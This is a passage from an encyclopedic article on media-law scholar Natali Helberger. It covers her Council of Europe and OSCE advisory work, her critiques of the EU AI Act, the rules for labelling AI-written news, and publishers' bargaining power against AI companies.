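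Her Dutch posts are more varied. The academy's committee examined how the pandemic had affected science, scientists and public trust in science. Also in 2021, Helberger was first author of a report for ZonMw, the Dutch funder of health research, on the legal and social conditions for using technology to leave lockdown. According to her CV, she also chaired a committee for the research centre WODC that supervised a study of whether new technology was changing the meaning of "personal data". Outside the Netherlands, she has advised the media regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg since 2017, and HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, lists her as a member of its academic advisory council in *Natali Helberger, Prof. Dr*.

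The CV is less reliable on when posts ended. The University of Amsterdam page still lists her as the current chair of MSI-DIG, although that committee's mandate ended in December 2021.

### The Council of Europe committees

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, and is different from the European Council, where EU heads of government meet. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and issues non-binding recommendations and guidelines, but it cannot legislate as the EU does.

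Expert committees prepare many of these texts. Helberger first joined one in 2018, as an elected member of MSI-AUT, which dealt with the human rights aspects of automated data processing and AI. She later chaired MSI-DIG, the Committee of Experts on Freedom of Expression and Digital Technologies, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020). She was the only candidate, and the members elected her unanimously at their first meeting, held online in September 2020. The Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2020) lists her as the representative of the Netherlands.

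MSI-DIG had to prepare a guidance note on content moderation and a recommendation on how digital technologies affect freedom of expression. Joe McNamee drafted the note, and Alexandra Borchardt and Cristian Vaccari drafted the recommendation. Helberger led the discussion of these drafts.

Helberger was one of six independent experts whom the Council of Europe's Secretary General appointed to the next committee, the Committee of Experts on Increasing Resilience of the Media (MSI-RES). IViR's profile wrongly lists her as its current chair. The members elected Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, as chair at their first meeting in spring 2022. They re-elected him in March 2023, and he still presided at their last meeting in October 2023. At the first meeting, the committee asked Helberger and Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute to draft guidelines on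 AI in journalism (Council of Europe, 2022). This probably gave her more influence over the text than chairing the committee would have.

### Drafting guidelines for AI in journalism

Helberger and Fletcher wrote successive drafts, which the thirteen members, a steering committee of member states and observers from other organisations then discussed. Generative AI spread through newsrooms during the drafting. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2023) records that members asked at the March 2023 meeting whether the advice on training data needed rethinking as a result. The final text mentions generative AI repeatedly and includes advice to take particular care in checking its output.

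Other changes were compromises. In March the committee had agreed to call on media organisations to disclose which of their editorial processes used AI. The final version asks for disclosure only where AI might meaningfully affect people's rights or their interpretation of the news. Editors therefore don't have to disclose minor uses such as spell-checking, but they also decide which effects are meaningful. In October members worried about asking public broadcasters to share their technology with private competitors, and settled on sharing "only where feasible". The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2023) on the last meeting records that they added copyright to the risks newsrooms should assess, but decided that a full treatment would go beyond the scope of the guidelines.

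The steering committee adopted the text on 30 November 2023, and it appeared in print in March 2024 as the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism*. The advice covers each stage from the first idea to daily use. A regional newspaper that wants software to summarise town council meetings would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The editors establish what problem the software should solve and whether it serves the paper's mission. Buying it counts as an editorial decision, so one person, usually the editor-in-chief, answers for the results.
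2. They assess the risks, including errors, bias, privacy and copyright, and try out a prototype. Journalists, technical staff and, where possible, readers have a say.
3. They question the supplier. A checklist covers the data used to train the system, tests for bias, and whether the supplier may reuse the paper's articles, perhaps to build a competing product. It also asks whether the supplier will delete the paper's data if the paper moves to someone else.
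4. Once the software is running, journalists check its summaries for false or missing information and also examine the process that produced them. The paper trains its staff and keeps reviewing whether the system still does its job.
5. The paper tells readers about the software where this matters to them and gives them a way to complain.

Under the guidelines, if the newspaper also personalises its website, readers should be able to see and adjust their profiles, and to choose between different kinds of personalisation or turn it off. The paper should regularly remind them of this choice. These recommendations are very close to Helberger's research on recommenders, in which readers' control over the settings was one of the main defences against paternalism.

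The checklist covers a problem that most ethical codes for journalists leave out. A small newspaper rarely builds its own AI, so its values depend partly on choices a supplier made long before. Under the guidelines, suppliers should respect editorial independence, warn of changes to their products and disclose when a system may work badly for a paper with little data. States should fund responsible AI in journalism and encourage regulators or press councils to draw up standard contract clauses.

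The AI guidelines are not legally binding. They use the word "should" throughout, there are no penalties, and nobody has the task of checking compliance. They also rank one level below a formal recommendation. The steering committee adopted them itself, as the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2024) shows. At the same meeting, it approved a draft on abusive lawsuits against journalists and sent it for adoption to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all member states. A recommendation from the ministers would not have been binding either, but it would have had the governments' political support.

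A newspaper can still give the advice legal force by writing items from the checklist into its contract with a supplier. A large publisher may manage this, but a local paper negotiating with one of the biggest AI companies will probably have to accept the standard terms. The proposal for model clauses is therefore more important than its place near the end of the guidelines suggests. The News Media Coalition's *NMC Review of CoE Guidelines on Responsible AI Implementation in Journalism* shows that the industry noticed the guidelines, but a trade body's review is weak evidence of what newsrooms do with them.

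### The OSCE manual on media freedom

Another of Helberger's advisory projects extended beyond newsrooms to the companies that distribute their work. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has an independent representative who monitors media freedom in its 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. In October 2025, his office and the Forum on Information and Democracy published *Safeguarding Media Freedom in the Age of Big Tech Platforms and AI*, a policy manual by Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues (2025).

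Helberger and Anya Schiffrin chaired the project and are two of the manual's six authors. The OSCE (2025) calls them co-chairs of the steering committee, although the manual lists that committee without them. More than 150 experts contributed over about a year. The authors also interviewed platforms and received over 30 submissions in a public consultation.

The manual's central argument is that three problems of journalism make each other worse. When platforms show news to fewer people, publishers earn less and have less money to protect reporters from online abuse. Reporters who fear abuse may then avoid the subjects that most need coverage. The manual therefore discusses requiring platforms to carry news, funding journalism through payments or levies, and designing safer online services.

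These remedies have drawbacks. Someone has to define which media deserve a guaranteed place, and a government hostile to the press could use that power to promote friendly outlets, so the authors ask for strong safeguards. Payments from platforms are also a problem, because a newspaper that depends on Google's money has a reason to want Google to remain large. Schiffrin and colleagues regard such measures as short-term help and want states to support alternative ways of distributing and financing news. Helberger made a similar point about pay television in 2005, warning that forcing open a dominant system could entrench it.

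The manual has even less formal authority than the journalism guidelines. No committee of states adopted it, and it carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OSCE or its participating states.

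## Positions on generative AI and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the Council of Europe guidelines and the OSCE manual, and companies that break it can face large fines. Helberger began criticising the Act while legislators were still negotiating it. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, she published an essay on the draft with Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies communication and computer science at Northwestern University.

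### How the draft sorted AI systems

The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use intended by the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Systems intended for sensitive areas listed in an annex, such as education, policing and recruitment, counted as high-risk. Their providers had to check the training data, document how the system worked and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes had lighter transparency requirements. A few practices were banned, and nearly everything else had no special obligations.

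Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argue that generative AI doesn't fit the Act's scheme because it has no fixed purpose. The same program can write poems, grade essays or produce software code, depending on what the user asks for. It also spreads much faster than older AI, since anyone with ordinary communication skills can use it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months. Its developers had trained it on some 300 billion words from sources including personal data, news and literature.

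An employer with 400 applications for one job could buy a program built to rank applicants. The draft AI Act listed recruitment as a high-risk use, so the program's provider had to look for bias before selling it. But the employer could also paste the applications into a general chatbot and ask for the ten best. The chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment, and a clause in the draft allowed the provider to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Applicants face much the same danger from either tool, yet nobody had to check the chatbot for bias before its release, and the employer's duties were unclear.

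Legislators could instead have treated every general chatbot as high-risk, even when a pupil was using it for help with a poem, because somebody else might use it for hiring. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this risked over-regulation.

### Three proposals

Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed making general-purpose AI a "general-risk" category with its own duties. Providers would have to address data quality and bias from the start, however their customers later used the system. They also wanted rules on what they call "extraction fairness", which concerns whether the people whose work went into the training data knew about it, agreed to it, and received credit or payment.

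Helberger and Diakopoulos also wanted providers of very large models to monitor systemic risks regularly, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms. The European Parliament was then considering adding AI-written text that readers might mistake for human writing to the high-risk list. The two scholars replied that authenticity might not be the main problem. People might rely too much on a chatbot's legal advice, for example, or regulators might be unable to keep up with the number of cases. Nobody could yet say which risks would turn out to be serious, so they preferred continuous monitoring to a list that is difficult to change. Through monitoring, the provider in the recruitment example might discover that thousands of employers were using its chatbot to rank people.

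Finally, they proposed that regulators examine the terms AI companies set for their customers. OpenAI already had a list of riskier uses, including therapy, finance and news, and the provider of the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited medical advice. Such terms can encourage responsible use, but the stronger party writes them and can pass its liability on to the weaker one. A contract might make an employer responsible for any bias in the chatbot it uses without giving it the information needed to find that bias.

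### The proposals and the adopted Act

The adopted Act of 2024 comes closest to the first proposal. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply however people later use a model. Since August 2025, providers have had to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only part of extraction fairness. A photographer may learn from the summary that a company probably used her pictures, but the Act gives her no right to payment.

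Under the Act, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This closes much of the gap in the draft. However, it places the heaviest burden on the employer, who knows least about how the model was trained, whereas Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted regulation to start with the company that trained it.

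The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Fazlioglu explains in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. These rules, including the employer's duties, had been due to apply to recruitment tools that August. The amendments kept the Act's risk-based structure but widened the legal basis for using sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help applicants, because it is hard to test whether a chatbot disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it.

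On systemic risk, the match is partial. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks, which resembles what Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed, but it selects the models differently. The DSA applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

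C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would reach 1.08 × 10²⁵ and be over it. Either model could have 200 million users or none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and reach is one of the criteria, but the starting point is computing power, whereas Helberger and Diakopoulos emphasised scale of use.

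Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a similar criticism of the Act in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They object that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, although a smaller model can do widespread damage if many institutions depend on it. For example, a language model's biases could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They consider the DSA's approach better, which supports Helberger's choice of the DSA as a model for regulation. However, the DSA also leaves the first assessment to the company, and the platforms' reports have largely failed to cover the risks of their own recommender systems.

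The proposal on contracts is the one least reflected in the Act. The Act requires providers to pass on certain information and allows for voluntary model terms, but regulators have no general power to review whether an AI company's terms are fair. Parliament's 2023 version would have restricted unfair terms imposed on small companies, but the final text dropped this restriction. None of the main amendments that Fazlioglu lists fills the gap.

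These similarities don't show that the essay influenced the Act. The draft already contained a definition of general-purpose AI when the essay appeared, and many others were proposing changes at the time.

### Labels on AI-written news

Helberger's later work on the Act is mostly about the media, where the main rules concern transparency. Article 50, which sets out these rules, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *Who has to say it was AI?* from the Media and Journalism Research Center. Article 50's main duties for generative AI fall on providers and on "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as newspapers.

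| Duty | Who has it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | Provider | Standard editing tools |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter duty for art and satire |
| Disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review and editorial responsibility |

The 2026 amendments postponed the deadline for machine-readable marking. The Commission had proposed the extra time only for systems already on the market before August 2026. A newspaper's duty to disclose AI-written text is separate and now applies.

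The exception for edited text could exempt almost everything a newspaper publishes. If software writes a report on a council meeting, an editor reads and approves it, and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility, the newspaper need not tell readers that a machine wrote it. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli et al., 2024), which Helberger co-wrote, argues for a narrower reading. Under that reading, disclosure would be unnecessary only if a journalist had substantially transformed the text, and paraphrasing it would not be enough. Newspapers would not need to label articles for which they used AI only for research.

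This would be a reasonable change to the law, but it is a strained interpretation of the current Act, which exempts text that has undergone "human review". An editor can review an article without rewriting it. Piasecki and colleagues argue more convincingly that readers trust some authors more than others, and cannot choose between human and machine authors without knowing which they are reading.

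To find out what readers expect, the researchers ran an experiment with 227 people from a larger survey of 1,448 in the Netherlands. Participants saw news headlines on a generic website. The headlines covered a neutral topic, a private donation to the national museum, and a politicised one, rising immigration. A label attributed the article either to a human journalist or to AI. The researchers studied whether people felt manipulated and how much control they wanted, such as extra information or a way to filter news by source. People wanted to know who had produced the news whether or not the topic was controversial.

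That finding counts against limiting labels to sensitive subjects, and Piasecki and colleagues suggest that always labelling AI-generated news might work better. But the participants were judging invented headlines, and wanting information doesn't show that a label helps anyone assess an article. According to a contribution on AI labels from AlgoSoc, generic labels, which state only that AI generated something, can confuse people. The obvious compromise is a label that explains what the software did and who checked the result. MJRC's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026) announces a study of how European news organisations apply the rule during its first year, which should soon make it clearer whether newsrooms will adopt anything like this.

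In September 2024 Helberger also wrote an expert opinion for Switzerland's Federal Media Commission, *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, on what the two texts mean for journalism.

### Imagining risks before they appear

The 2023 essay left the practical problem of how a company could think of the unknown risks it has to monitor. Helberger, Diakopoulos and Kimon Kieslich, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, tried asking people to write short stories about the future. In *Anticipating Impacts*, first published in 2023, they collected scenarios about generative AI in the news media from 119 people, including news consumers, technology developers and content creators. They compared the harms each group expected and the remedies it proposed, and asked for opinions on the draft Act's transparency duties. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the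 United States wrote about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots and explained why these mattered to them. The effects people imagined varied with their background and attitudes to AI.

The method is useful for finding risks that engineers might overlook, because a parent or a freelance journalist knows situations a developer has never been in. It can't show how likely those risks are. Popular fears may also come from the news, so a harm that appears in many stories is not necessarily common.

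The 2024 European Parliament elections were a good example of this. Helberger and de Vreese (2024) wrote *Caught between grand ambitions and small print* during those elections. They begin with alarming headlines about deepfakes and ask what the fuss is about. The Act treats AI systems intended to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk, but exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. The word "intended" also raises the difficulty from 2023 again, because a campaign can use a general chatbot to write thousands of personalised messages even though its provider didn't design it for that purpose.

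Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated the influence of generative AI on the results, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their finding weakens the case for emergency rules against deepfakes. It has less bearing on Helberger's increasing focus, which is how dependent political parties and newspapers are becoming on the companies that supply the technology.

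*LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as media technology. News organisations already use them to produce and distribute news, so the models raise questions of press freedom under the European Convention on Human Rights. Helberger and colleagues go further in the Council of Europe study of June 2026, concluding that making AI safe is not enough, because its effect on democracy also depends on who controls the infrastructure and decides what to build. They want governments to support "public interest innovation", including open data and systems that work together. They are also fairly positive about what AI can do. For example, AI translation can help political parties and newspapers reach people they often miss, and smaller organisations can afford forms of communication that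 used to be too expensive.

### Enforcement and "democratic digital sovereignty"

Helberger's clearest political statement on the Act appeared in October 2025, when technology companies were asking the EU to delay it. In *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025) respond that the EU should apply the rules now and improve them through use. They accept cutting bureaucracy but reject any reduction in protection.

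The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy encourages sectors from farming to healthcare to adopt AI. The Commission hopes that this demand will support European suppliers. Helberger and her two co-authors argue that demand needs regulation. They say it lets doctors rely on legal standards and spend less time finding a safe product, reduces legal uncertainty for investors, and eases consumers' worries.

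They also think buying European is not enough, because replacing an American cloud company with an equally dominant European one would leave power just as concentrated. They use "democratic digital sovereignty" to mean Europe's ability to decide democratically on the rules and values of its digital society. This would involve open protocols, rights for citizens to contest decisions, support for journalists and researchers who hold companies to account, and regulators that depend less on the firms they supervise. It would also include the freedom not to use AI. They propose a "Continental AI Democracy Action plan" to go with the EU's industrial plans.

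Helberger's argument about power is consistent with her earlier research on platforms and more convincing than the essay's economic argument. But the concept covers so much, from energy use to citizen participation, that it would be hard to tell when Europe had achieved it. The essay acknowledges that the approach may raise short-term costs but does not estimate them.

### The case that the rules deter investment

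Critics of the Act argue that compliance diverts money and staff from product development, and that uncertainty makes investors wait. Large companies can afford lawyers, so the burden may fall hardest on the European start-ups that are supposed to replace them. Users can also lose out, as when Apple held back new AI features in the EU in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause, although Helberger and her co-authors tend to suggest that the pressure for delay was only American.

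The best evidence for this side concerns an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the regulation took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, the number of new ones fell by half, and they estimated that consumers were worse off as a result. The study does not measure the value of the privacy people gained, and the AI Act's heavier duties apply to far fewer products. But it shows that a broad digital law can have serious drawbacks, and Helberger names the same regulation in her essay as part of Europe's framework for innovation.

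Evidence on the AI Act itself is thinner. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 white paper based on interviews with companies, found that firms struggled less with the Act than with overlaps between it and other EU rules, such as those for medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small companies often could not tell which rules applied to them. These findings support Helberger's distinction between simplifying the rules and weakening them. But interviews can't measure investment that never happened, and they miss founders who went elsewhere.

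The claim that regulation increases demand is also largely untested. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation, but this does not show that they would use AI more if it were regulated. There is better evidence that digital rules can be costly than that they encourage adoption, but very little of it concerns the AI Act, and the effects of the Act's high-risk rules will remain unknown for longer because those rules have been postponed.

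The 2026 amendments contain some of what each side wanted. They reduce the overlap with product safety law, which fits the simplification Helberger and her co-authors accept, and they ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. But they soften the duty to ensure that staff understand AI and delay the protections for high-risk systems.

### News organisations and AI companies

Helberger continued to write about unequal power in 2026. AlgoSoc lists "Understanding AI transparency", written with Marilù Miotto, in March, and "Shared responsibility, unequal power", written with four co-authors, on 1 June. The second is about the limits of multi-stakeholder governance in the EU, the kind of cooperation that her 2018 proposal for platforms depended on. She published further pieces on 16 June and 21 September, and AlgoSoc published "Strengthening the media's bargaining power over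 Generative AI" on 23 October.

News publishers are in a weak position because AI companies use their articles and can also take their readers. A chatbot that summarises a local paper's story gives people less reason to visit the paper's website, where it earns advertising revenue. The paper can refuse access, but an AI company with thousands of other sources loses little. The Council of Europe study describes this competition from AI assistants and search summaries as a threat to the viability of journalism.

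In *Media, Democracy and Generative AI*, Colom, Poblet and Murray (2026) reviewed 221 sources on the problem for The Data Tank, a data governance organisation. They find that separate licensing deals between large publishers and large AI companies do little for small media. The alternatives include collective licensing, as in Denmark, a levy on AI companies, and arbitration when negotiations fail. Helberger was announced as a speaker for The Data Tank's online panel on the next steps for EU policy, *Strengthening Media’s Bargaining Power over Generative AI*. The Reuters Institute describes new coalitions of publishers that negotiate with AI companies together.

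In a related case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher sued Google because its Gemini chatbot retrieves and summarises press articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that press publishers' existing rights should cover this use. The court does not have to follow him. Schrepel, in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can.

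If Schrepel is right, stronger copyright may change little, since a right to refuse is useful only to the extent that the owner can exercise it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox* makes a similar point and argues that a duty to negotiate, with arbitration as a last resort, would work better. It also warns that publishers who opt out could lose visibility and income. Collective bargaining and arbitration would help small newspapers more than another exclusive right. But the OSCE manual treats payments to publishers only as short-term help, and the public infrastructure Helberger called for in June 2026 would have to provide the longer-term alternative.
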